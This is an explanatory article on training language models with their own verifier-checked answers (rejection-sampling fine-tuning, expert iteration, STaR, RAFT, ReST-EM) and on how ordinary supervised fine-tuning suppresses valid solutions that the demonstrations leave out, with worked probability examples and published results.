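# Training a model on its own verified answers to cover valid solutions that demonstrations leave out

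## Why one written answer leaves other right answers untaught

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. They then usually adapt it to a task by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the answers in a dataset. These answers are called demonstrations, and people write most of them.

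Datasets for mathematics and programming tend to hold one demonstration per question. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, describe collecting more by hand as laborious. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that a single mathematical question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in how they are written. Many questions also allow several methods. A valid alternative is a correct answer that uses a different method from the demonstration and is missing from the dataset.

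One family of training methods is meant to fill this gap without more human-written answers. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes many answers, a check removes the wrong ones, and training continues on the rest. Expert iteration repeats that cycle, and self-distillation trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes when its prompt contains a correct answer. How much these methods have to repair depends on how SFT affects the missing answers.

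### How a model scores a whole answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they write them one at a time. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$P(s \mid q) = P(s_1 \mid q) \times P(s_2 \mid q, s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_T \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{T-1})$$

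Here q is the question and s is an answer made of the tokens s₁ to s_T. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written, and it depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.36. A long answer has a tiny probability even when each token is likely, so a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

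SFT minimises the negative logarithm of the demonstration's probability. Writing s* for the demonstration, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(s^* \mid q) = -\log P(s^*_1 \mid q) - \log P(s^*_2 \mid q, s^*_1) - \cdots - \log P(s^*_T \mid q, s^*_1, \dots, s^*_{T-1})$$

The middle token, with probability 0.5, contributes 0.69 of the three-token answer's total loss of 1.02. The loss reaches zero only when every demonstrated token has probability one.

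The demonstration is the only answer in this formula, and no term measures correctness. *RASFT* (2026), a paper on adapting SFT to the model's own attempts, describes the result as uniform, token-by-token imitation of only one possible solution path. The model also writes nothing during this training. At each position it receives the demonstration's earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing, so it never sees the opening steps of a different method unless the demonstration shares them.

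### What the loss does to answers nobody wrote

An invented example makes the effect easy to follow. Take one question with four valid methods, A, B, C and D. Before fine-tuning, the model gives them probabilities 0.30, 0.15, 0.049 and 0.001. Wrong answers share the remaining 0.50. The dataset holds one demonstration, and it uses method B. (Each method really covers a great many differently worded answers; the example treats each as a single item.)

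The five probabilities must sum to one, so whatever B gains, the others lose between them. In the simplest case, training raises only B's score, and the probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor. When B's probability reaches 0.575, each of the others has halved.

| Answer | Before SFT | Partway through | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B, valid, the demonstration | 0.15 | 0.575 | 1 |
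| C, valid | 0.049 | 0.0245 | 0 |
| D, valid | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| All wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

SFT reduces the probability of method A by the same proportion as that of the wrong answers, even though A is correct and was the model's most likely valid method at the start. The three unwritten valid methods begin with a combined probability of 0.35, against 0.50 for the wrong answers. Partway through training, both totals have halved, to 0.175 and 0.25.

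Real training also changes the other answers' scores, by amounts that follow from the loss. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The derivative of the loss with respect to an item's score is that item's current probability, minus one if the item is the demonstrated one. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) writes this as the model's prediction minus the target. In the example, a training step pushes B's score up in proportion to 0.85 and the other scores down in proportion to their probabilities: 0.30 for A, 0.049 for C, 0.001 for D and a combined 0.50 for the wrong answers. More probable answers therefore lose a somewhat larger share of their probability than less probable ones, so the equal halving in the table is an approximation.

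Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) named this problem program aliasing in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*. They trained networks to write short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. In one example, the program must turn a given starting grid into a given final one. A loop that runs exactly four times works, as does a loop that runs until the robot meets a marker. If the dataset contains the four-times version, SFT assigns a high loss to the other. Both programs give the same result on the specified grid, but they would behave differently on a grid where the robot starts on top of a marker, so whether both are correct depends on how one checks.

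### More annotators, and what frequencies leave out

Collecting answers from more people only partly solves this problem. Suppose ten annotators answer the example question, seven with method B and three with method A. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives B probability 0.7 and A probability 0.3. This improves coverage of A, but C and D still get zero probability. B's higher probability also reflects the annotators' habits, since B is no more valid than A.

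Joshi and colleagues generalize this by distinguishing between matching how often a demonstrator gives each answer and learning which answers are right. Fitting by likelihood aims at the first, which can require far more information because every question with n correct answers adds n − 1 numbers describing the demonstrator's preferences among them.

In the paper's smallest counterexample, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both are. The demonstrator always writes 0, so both hypotheses fit any number of demonstrations perfectly. A learner that maximises likelihood over every answering rule compatible with either hypothesis may therefore still output 1 on a new question, which is wrong if only 0 is correct. This is a worst-case theorem and doesn't predict how any particular network will behave. But it shows that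 even many demonstrations may not reveal whether an unwritten answer is valid, in which case that information has to come from another source.

The same paper contains the best reason to doubt that leaving A, C and D untaught matters. Someone who asks a question needs only one good answer, and a competitor at a mathematical olympiad wins a gold medal with any single correct solution per problem. On the invented question, SFT raised the chance of a right answer from 0.50 to 1.

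A model that has learned only one method will meet other problems where that method is awkward or where the model makes a mistake carrying it out. A second method would be useful for those problems. Ni and colleagues argue roughly this, saying that repeated exposure to one solution per problem makes the model overconfident, and that it then fails on unseen problems even with several attempts.

### Why the suppression is partial in practice

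The zeros in the table's last column are for an idealised model that can set each answer's probability separately and is trained until it stops changing. Real networks use the same parameters for every answer, and developers stop training them before that point.

Because responses share parameters, training on a demonstration can even raise the probability of an alternative for a while. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* ran SFT on small models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) with 5,000 examples of human preference data, then tracked the probability of the demonstration and many other responses on 500 of those prompts. The demonstration's probability rose throughout. Rephrasings of it rose at first and later fell, while ungrammatical responses fell from the start. The thesis attributes this to two opposing effects. Learning the demonstration also lifts text that resembles it, while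 the sum-to-one constraint pushes everything else down. Once the demonstration is close to certain, the lift fades and the downward push dominates. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives the same sum-to-one explanation for SFT on code.

These experiments used chat responses, where "another method" has no clear meaning. If the explanation also holds for mathematics, a valid alternative solution that shares little text with the demonstration should get little of the early lift.

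Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much probability SFT leaves for alternatives at single tokens. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on a dataset of software tool calls. They then looked at positions where the wording was fairly open, meaning that the original model gave the demonstrated token a probability of at most 0.85 even with the demonstration in its prompt. At those positions, SFT raised the demonstrated token's probability from 0.10 to 0.94 on average. The combined probability of the five tokens that the original model had ranked highest fell from 0.88 to 0.05.

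So the alternatives lost about 94 per cent of their probability, and one of those five tokens would still appear in about one in twenty draws. The measurement covers only one model, one dataset and training prompts. Nobody checked whether the suppressed tokens led to correct answers, and many were paraphrases, such as "create" for "get".

Before fine-tuning, a model can assign very different probabilities to two equivalent answers. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research, gives an example with two short Python functions that add two lists element by element. The human version stores the intermediate result in a variable and converts it to a list on the next line. The version produced by the model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, does everything in one line and names its inputs differently.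 The model gave the human function a log-probability of −84.32 and its own −36.64. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's own function was about 5 × 10²⁰ times as probable.

The two functions use the same method and differ only in variable names and one extra line, so the model's version is hardly a valid alternative in the strict sense. SFT on the human function would still train the model to remove those differences. The IBM group instead trained on the model's own answer wherever a check accepted it.

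### Verifiers, modes and pass@k

The verifier is whatever decides whether a sampled answer is correct. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Unit tests can serve as the verifier for code, and an automatic proof checker can do so for formal mathematics. When a question has a short final result, the verifier usually compares the answer with the known result. For open-ended questions, a second language model may act as judge. Unlike demonstrations, a verifier can judge an answer that no person wrote.

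A mode is an answer, or a family of similar answers, that already has high probability under the model. In the invented example, A is the largest valid mode and B is a smaller one. D appears in only one sample in a thousand, so it is not a mode.

The usual measure of what a model can reach with repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k averages this over the problems. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reads a small k as a measure of how readily correct answers come, and a large k as a measure of how much the model covers. Two models that Chen and colleagues imagine, each facing the same two problems, show why the readings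 can disagree:

| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated model | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Spread-out model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 99.5% |

Ordinary SFT can move a model toward the first row. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 4.4 per cent after the first pass through the data to 7.4 per cent after the fourth. Meanwhile, pass@256 fell from 65.2 to 44.5 per cent, and the score with about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5 to 63.0 per cent. On any single problem, pass@1 and pass@256 can only rise or fall together, so the model must have improved on some problems while losing its small chance of solving others. The probability of its most likely answer kept growing, and that answer was often wrong.

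In this experiment the model gave only a final answer, so the result shows probability concentrating on one guess and is not direct evidence of lost methods. Pass@k would be a poor measure of lost methods anyway. In the invented example, the model at convergence scores 100 per cent at every k, even though it uses only one of the four methods.

If the model trains on its own verified answers, A, C and D could enter the training set, and the loss could then reward them. Does this training in fact reward valid answers that no human wrote? And how strongly does it favour answers the model already tends to produce? If it favours them strongly, A, with a probability of 0.30, could gain while D, at 0.001, is still not learned.

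## How the loop works: sample, check, keep and fine-tune

One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning starts from a set of questions, a verifier and a model that already answers some of the questions correctly. The questions do not each need a written solution, but people still have to supply a few worked examples, which go into the prompt to show the model what an answer should look like. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a version they named ReST-EM on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, checking only the final answers, and on 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset, checking with test cases.

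### One round, step by step

The model first writes several answers to every question. Their variety depends mainly on a setting called temperature. The sampling program divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they become 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.7. Near zero, the program picks the likelier token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer on every run.

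Singh and colleagues sampled 32 answers per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem at temperature 0.7, drawing each token from the 40 most likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 and 10 to 30 or more answers per question as common settings. He warns that too few answers make the training noisy or biased.

If we sample 32 answers at temperature 1 to the invented question with four valid methods, on average 9.6 use method A, 4.8 use B, 1.6 use C and 16 are wrong. Method D averages 0.03 answers, so a batch of this size will usually contain none.

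The verifier then removes the 16 wrong answers. Some developers add further checks. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used Python to recompute every calculation in answers to GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They threw out answers with an arithmetic error, even if the final number was right.

The next step is to decide how many of the surviving answers to keep. The model gets easy questions right more often than hard ones, so easy questions would dominate the dataset if every correct answer were kept. If the model solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and another in 10 per cent, 32 samples of each give about 29 correct answers to the first and 3 to the second. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten per problem, which would leave 10 answers to the first and 3 to the second.

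Yuan and colleagues removed near-copies instead. They grouped the correct answers by the list of equations each contained and kept one from each group as a distinct solution. With Meta's LLaMA-7B, 100 samples per question produced an average of 53.3 correct answers but only 5.25 distinct solutions. Even 5.25 overstates the number of different methods, because the rule treats 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different equations.

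Yuan and colleagues added the model's answers to the human demonstrations, while Singh and colleagues left the demonstrations out, arguing that human answers may be unavailable or may not be the best ones to learn from.

The fine-tuning step is ordinary SFT, with the kept answers in place of the demonstration. Singh and colleagues' algorithm stops training when the reward on a separate set of validation questions no longer improves.

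### Restarting or continuing

The fine-tuned model can write the next batch of answers, and developers choose which model to train on them. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) kept training the current model, a practice Lambert also describes. Singh and colleagues used the latest model only to write the answers, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them each time. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also restarted from the base model, to avoid overfitting.

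The main argument for restarting is that repeated training on a narrow task damages other abilities. Singh and colleagues tested both options on code. The two scored similarly on APPS, but restarting did clearly better on a different programming benchmark.

Restarting from the base model each round can help or hurt coverage of valid solutions that the demonstrations leave out. A restart returns every method to the probability it had in the base model, including methods that an earlier round suppressed. But what the model learned in earlier rounds carries over only through the new batch. If method C appeared in the first batch but not the second, the restarted model gets no training on C unless the developer also keeps the old data.

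### Why a correct answer earns credit whoever wrote it

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. They treat the fact that a question received a correct answer as observed, and which correct answer it received as hidden. SFT has no hidden part because the demonstration specifies the answer.

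In the derivation, x is a question, y is an answer and p(y|x) is the model's probability of writing y when given x. The reward r(x, y) is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. O = 1 stands for the event that the answer is correct. The quantity to maximise is the logarithm of that event's probability:

$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y r(x,y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, but the reward removes the wrong ones, leaving the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For the invented question, this is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.049 + 0.001 = 0.50, and its logarithm is −0.69. All four methods contribute to this sum, whereas the SFT loss included only method B.

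Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so EM works with a lower bound on this quantity. It introduces a second distribution, q(y|x), which may spread its probability over the answers in any way:

$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \;\geq\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log r(x,y) \;-\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The first sum is zero if q gives probability only to correct answers. If q gives any probability to a wrong answer, the sum is minus infinity because it includes the logarithm of zero. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the model's own distribution. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

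The best q therefore avoids every wrong answer and otherwise stays as close as possible to the model. The solution is the model's own distribution multiplied by the reward:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we divide by the total to make the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the four valid methods have a total probability of 0.50, so dividing by it doubles each probability, to 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.098 for C and 0.002 for D. The bound then equals −0.69, which is exactly the quantity it was meant to approximate. Putting all of q on B, as SFT does, gives a bound of −1.90.

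Neither factor in the formula refers to a demonstration. The reward depends only on the question and the answer, so a correct answer is rewarded regardless of who first wrote it. Method B's share is half of A's only because the model was half as likely to write it.

"Best" here means only the highest score. An even split among the four methods would score only −1.87, because it is far from the model's current distribution. The formula keeps the model's own ratios among correct answers, so A still gets 300 times as much weight as D.

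Sampling and checking is a practical way to draw from q. The model produces answers in proportion to p, and discarding those with a reward of 0 leaves answers in proportion to r times p. This is rejection sampling in the statistician's sense, and it makes up the expectation step of EM. The maximisation step holds q fixed and fits the model to it by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

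where θ stands for the model's parameters. This is the SFT loss, averaged over the answers in q. It reaches its minimum when the model's distribution equals q.

| Answer | Before training | After SFT on B, at convergence | After one ideal round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B, valid, the demonstration | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C, valid | 0.049 | 0 | 0.098 |
| D, valid | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |
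| All wrong answers | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of training bring the chance of a right answer to 1, but only the ideal round preserves all four methods. That result depends on unlimited samples, a perfect verifier and an exact fit. A batch of 32 answers will probably contain none that use D, and a model that fits a batch without D exactly gives D a probability of zero, as SFT did.

If both steps of EM are exact, the bound never falls from one round to the next. Since the expectation step makes the bound exact, the logarithm of the success rate, averaged over the training questions, never falls either. This guarantee doesn't cover how many methods remain. It holds whether or not training restarts, because an exact maximisation ends at the same distribution wherever it begins, so restarting matters only because real fine-tuning is inexact.

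The practical algorithm also differs from the derivation in how it weights problems. In the derivation, q sums to one for every problem, but in the training set every kept answer counts once. Without a cap, a problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time would therefore have nine times the influence of one it solves 10 per cent of the time. The cap of ten answers per problem removes much of that difference.

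The loop is closely related to reinforcement learning, which also samples answers, scores them and raises the probability of those with a high reward. Zelikman and colleagues show that their filter follows from the standard formula for increasing expected reward. A wrong answer has a reward of zero and drops out of the formula, so it loses probability only because correct answers gain some. According to Singh and colleagues, the difference is that standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes, while EM collects a whole batch from a fixed model and then trains on it. Separating sampling from training saves memory, so Dong and colleagues need to load only one model at a time, compared with four for proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

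### Five versions of the loop

Researchers trained models on improved versions of their own output before applying the idea to language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. That method and its four successors differ mainly in where the better answers come from and how many of them are used for training.

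| Version | Source of better answers | Kept per question | Model that learns | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Anthony and colleagues) | Tree search guided by the network | One target per board position | A newly initialised network | Repeated |
| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | Greedy decoding, checked against the known answer | At most one | The original model | Until accuracy levels off |
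| RFT (Yuan and colleagues) | 100 samples, checked | Every distinct solution, plus the demonstration | The original model | One |
| RAFT (Dong and colleagues) | Highest-scoring of K samples | Exactly one | The current model | Until the reward levels off |
| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | 32 or 64 samples, checked | At most ten | The original model | Several |

Anthony and colleagues applied **expert iteration** to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite edges. A neural network, called the apprentice, proposes moves instantly. A slower tree search, called the expert, plays out thousands of continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert chooses a move for each position, and a new apprentice learns to predict those moves. The new apprentice then guides the next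 search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

The search added a lot to the network's own choice of moves. When guided by a trained network, it won 97 per cent of games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the unguided search's effort gave a win rate of 56 per cent. The final program learned without human games and won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move.

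In one experiment, the group trained one network on only the move that the search had chosen, and another on the share of the search's effort that each move had received. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was stronger by about 50 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The second kind of target gives credit to both moves when two are nearly equally good. The search also tries every available move at least once, so every move has some share in the apprentice's training target, whereas sampling from a language model doesn't guarantee that every valid solution will appear.

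STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, applied the loop to written reasoning. It started with GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters), a large set of questions with known final answers, and about ten examples with worked reasoning. The model wrote one chain of reasoning per question by greedy decoding. If the final answer was right, the reasoning went into the training set. If it was wrong, the model tried again with the correct answer as a hint. The researchers then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on all the reasoning that had reached a correct answer, and the fine-tuned model wrote the next batch.

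When adding two numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5 per cent accuracy after 16 rounds, against 76.3 per cent for a model that learned to write the sum without working. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5 per cent, against 60.0 per cent for GPT-J fine-tuned directly on the answers. GPT-3, about thirty times as large as GPT-J, scored 73.0 per cent after the same direct fine-tuning. Scores on GSM8K were much lower, at 10.7 per cent for STaR and 5.8 per cent for direct fine-tuning. Leaving out the hints lowered STaR's score by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and only 0.6 on GSM8K.

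These comparisons are with models trained to give bare answers, so they show that self-written reasoning beats no reasoning, but not whether it beats human demonstrations. For GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues compared the model's solutions with the human ones. The number of calculation steps matched in 53 to 57 per cent of cases. When it differed, the model's solution was usually shorter, sometimes because it skipped steps and occasionally because it found a new way to solve the problem. One solution ignored redundant details and solved a seven-step problem in a single step. So a few valid alternatives entered the training set, even with only one attempt per question.

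Zelikman et al. also tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using hints, but this produced worse models because more of the answers were right by luck, and the model learned the faulty reasoning behind them. Yuan et al. and Singh et al. later used 0.7 as their standard setting, perhaps because their models were stronger and so less likely to reach right answers by accident. A very weak model can't start the loop at all, and the older GPT-2 failed to do so even on arithmetic.

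In RFT, Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the human solutions and then used it to write new ones, so their samples come from a model that SFT has already pulled towards the demonstrations. In the invented example, the samples would come from the "partway" distribution, where B has 0.575 and C only 0.0245. ReST-EM avoids this shift from SFT in its first batch by sampling from the base model, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

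Dong and colleagues developed their version, RAFT, for chat, where answers vary in quality and are seldom simply right. A reward model, trained on human judgements of pairs of responses, scores K responses to each prompt, and the top one goes into the training set. Because RAFT selects by rank, a prompt with K poor responses still contributes one of them. They state that the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. RAFT can therefore reward answers that no human wrote, but it doesn't aim to cover several answers to the same prompt. Lambert suggests testing methods of this kind by training a second copy of the model on randomly chosen responses. If the model trained on top-scoring responses does no better, the reward model's scores are adding nothing useful.

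### Current use between stages of reinforcement learning

Developers now also use the loop as one step in a longer training sequence. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, Tencent's Robotics X and Hy Vision teams (2026) describe a model that reads images and text and is meant to guide robots. They placed rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning, a pattern they credit to DeepSeek.

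The first stage of reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at length before answering. The teams then took questions that had an answer but no reasoning and had this model write four chains of reasoning for each. Each chain had to pass the same automatic reward as in the first stage, and a second language model rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or poorly tied to the image. The teams also favoured questions on which all four attempts gave the same final answer. About one million examples remained. The teams trained the original pre-trained model on these examples, along with other questions that still had no reasoning, and then put it through the second stage of reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle once and judged that sufficient.

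Earlier in the process, people helped write and check a few tens of thousands of reasoning examples, mainly to establish the format. The model wrote all of the next million or so examples. The finished system averaged 65.6 per cent on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 per cent for a smaller model of the previous generation. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't show how much this step contributed.

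Four attempts per question is well below Lambert's usual range. On the invented question, four samples would include method A 76 per cent of the time and method C 18 per cent of the time. The agreement filter doesn't penalise different methods that reach the same result, but it probably removes many questions that the model answers correctly only once in four attempts.

The Tencent teams restarted from the pre-trained model because reinforcement learning had left the later model with a narrow range of outputs. Restarting discards that model's parameters but can't fully remove its tendencies, because the restarted model learned from reasoning it generated.

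## Which unwritten answers sampling can find

In the derivation, every correct answer earns credit in proportion to its probability. A real training set holds only the answers that the model happened to write, so a valid method that never turns up among the samples earns nothing. For an answer with probability p, the pass@k formula gives the chance that it appears at least once in k samples:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

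Applied to each method of the invented question separately, it gives these chances:

| Method | Probability per sample | Seen in 32 samples | Seen in 100 samples | Seen in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |
| B, the demonstration | 0.15 | 99.4% | almost certain | almost certain |
| C | 0.049 | 80% | 99.3% | almost certain |
| D | 0.001 | 3.2% | 9.5% | 63% |

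To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a rare method, a model needs about 3/p samples, where p is the chance that any one sample uses that method. That is 60 samples for C and 3,000 for D. Of those 3,000 answers, about 1,500 would be wrong and 1,350 would use A or B.

The chances in each column add up to the average number of methods found, which is 2.8 with 32 samples, 3.1 with 100 and 3.6 with 1,000. The likely methods appear almost immediately, and most later samples repeat methods already found.

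### What 100 samples per question turned up

Yuan and colleagues measured how quickly new solutions appear on the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K. They used Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models, which are several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The solution counts are still useful because the researchers used an explicit rule for which solutions count as different.

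When several answers had the same list of equations, Yuan and colleagues kept the one whose wording differed most from the other solutions in the set. They measured the difference by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

One of their printed examples asks what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The rule kept five solutions. Two calculate the pay per minute and multiply it by 50, one as 0.2 × 50 and the other as 50 × 0.2. A third converts 50 minutes to a fraction of an hour and multiplies by 12. The last two use a single line, 12 × 50/60 in one and 12 × (50/60) in the other. A teacher would probably count these five solutions as two or three methods.

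Some distinct solutions are invalid. In another example, a German class has 8 students. Eight more people become interested, a quarter of these drop out, and then two more leave, so 12 remain. One of the three kept solutions subtracts a quarter of all 16 people and omits the two who left, which also gives 12. Another reaches 12 by adding ten students for no reason. Yuan and colleagues consider the sampled solutions similar in quality to the human ones, but two of the three here contain faulty reasoning. Their counts of distinct solutions are therefore an upper limit on the number of valid methods found.

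| Samples per question | Distinct solutions, LLaMA-7B | Distinct solutions, LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

A single sample can't contain more than one solution, so these averages presumably include the human demonstration. If so, one sample from the 7B model added a new list of equations for only about 17 per cent of questions.

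The smaller model's count of solutions was still rising slowly at 100 samples per question. The last 50 samples added 1.3 solutions per question, or one new solution for every 38 answers. Yuan and colleagues conclude that finding more would take exponentially more sampling, and that the number of solutions to each question has an upper limit. They estimate that drawing 100 samples for every question took 10 GPU-hours with a 7B model and 4,300 with a 65B model.

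They then trained on the results. The last column of the next table is for training on solutions pooled from the two 7B and two 13B models.

| Model | Correct answers in 100 samples | Distinct solutions | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RFT on own samples | Accuracy after RFT on pooled samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 60.8 | 5.19 | 41.6% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
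| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 71.6 | 5.29 | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA-33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% | 56.5% |

The four smaller models gained five or six points from training on their own samples, and the 33B model gained nothing. The number of distinct solutions predicts the gain better than the number of correct answers does, since the 33B model had the most correct answers but the fewest distinct solutions.

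Extra copies of the same answers contributed very little. When Yuan and colleagues trained the four smaller models on all the correct answers, about 400,000 examples instead of the roughly 47,000 left after merging copies, three of the four did worse. Only LLaMA-7B did better, at 43.6 per cent against 41.7.

The variety in the training data also carried over to new questions, as measured by equation lists. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 samples for each test question and counted the different calculations that led to the right answer. Models trained only on the demonstrations found only one such calculation for many questions and hardly ever found more than eight. Models trained on the pooled solutions found more than ten much more often.

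### Fine-tuning before sampling narrows the search

The 33B model found fewer solutions even though it was the most accurate of the five. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. SFT had already trained their models on human solutions to the same questions, and a larger model can memorise more of them.

The invented example shows how this could happen. With the "partway" distribution from the first section, the chance of finding C in 100 samples falls from 99.3 to 92 per cent, and the chance of finding D falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. If SFT continues until the other answers have a tenth of their original probability, 95 per cent of samples are correct, but the chance of finding C falls to 39 per cent and the chance of finding D to 1 per cent. The 33B results have the same pattern of many correct answers and few distinct ones.

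Yuan and colleagues didn't sample from the 33B model before SFT, so they can't rule out that larger models are less varied to begin with. If memorisation is the cause, sampling from the base model, as Singh and colleagues did, should find more. A weak base model might need SFT first, though, because it may not write enough correct answers to train on. LLaMA-7B solved only 11 per cent of GSM8K test questions when prompted with eight worked examples.

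### Higher temperatures

Raising the temperature increases the chance of unlikely tokens, so it is the simplest way to look for rare answers. It also makes rare mistakes more likely. To put numbers on this for the invented question, suppose that the wrong answers are 50 different ones with probability 0.01 each, and treat each answer as a single choice. (In reality temperature acts on every token, so its effect on a long answer is harder to predict.)

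| Temperature | A | B | C | D | All wrong answers | D seen in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.545 | 0.202 | 0.041 | 0.0002 | 0.211 | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.726 | 27% |

At the common temperature of 0.7, method D is about six times less likely to be sampled than at 1.0. At 1.5 it is three times more likely than at 1.0, but nearly three quarters of the samples are wrong. Method C is less likely at both 0.7 and 1.5 than at 1.0, because methods A and B take a larger share of the samples at 0.7 and wrong answers take a larger share at 1.5.

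Yuan and colleagues tried a temperature of 1.0 on the 33B model. Correct answers per question fell 7 per cent, from 88.7 to 82.4, while distinct solutions rose 72 per cent, from 2.78 to 4.77. The 33B model still produced fewer distinct solutions than the 7B and 13B models did at 0.7. Yuan and colleagues accept that a better setting probably exists for large models, but searching for it with a 33B model was too expensive.

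Even a sampling temperature of 0.5 was too high for the much weaker GPT-J. On the addition task, Zelikman and colleagues found that the model's written working became meaningless and it stopped improving.

### Borrowing answers from other models

Models with different training tend to produce different solutions, so a solution that is rare for one may be common for another. Yuan and colleagues combined the samples from their two 7B and two 13B models and removed duplicates. This left 12.84 distinct solutions per question, compared with a little over 5 from each model alone. Adding the 33B model's samples raised the figure only to 13.65. Each smaller model was the only source of about 15 per cent of the final set, and the 33B model was the only source of 6.5 per cent.

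Part of the increase comes from sampling more, since the pool contains 400 answers per question and no single model wrote more than 100. But the small overlap suggests that using different models helped too. The four sets contain a total of 21 solutions per question, and about 60 per cent of these remained after merging.
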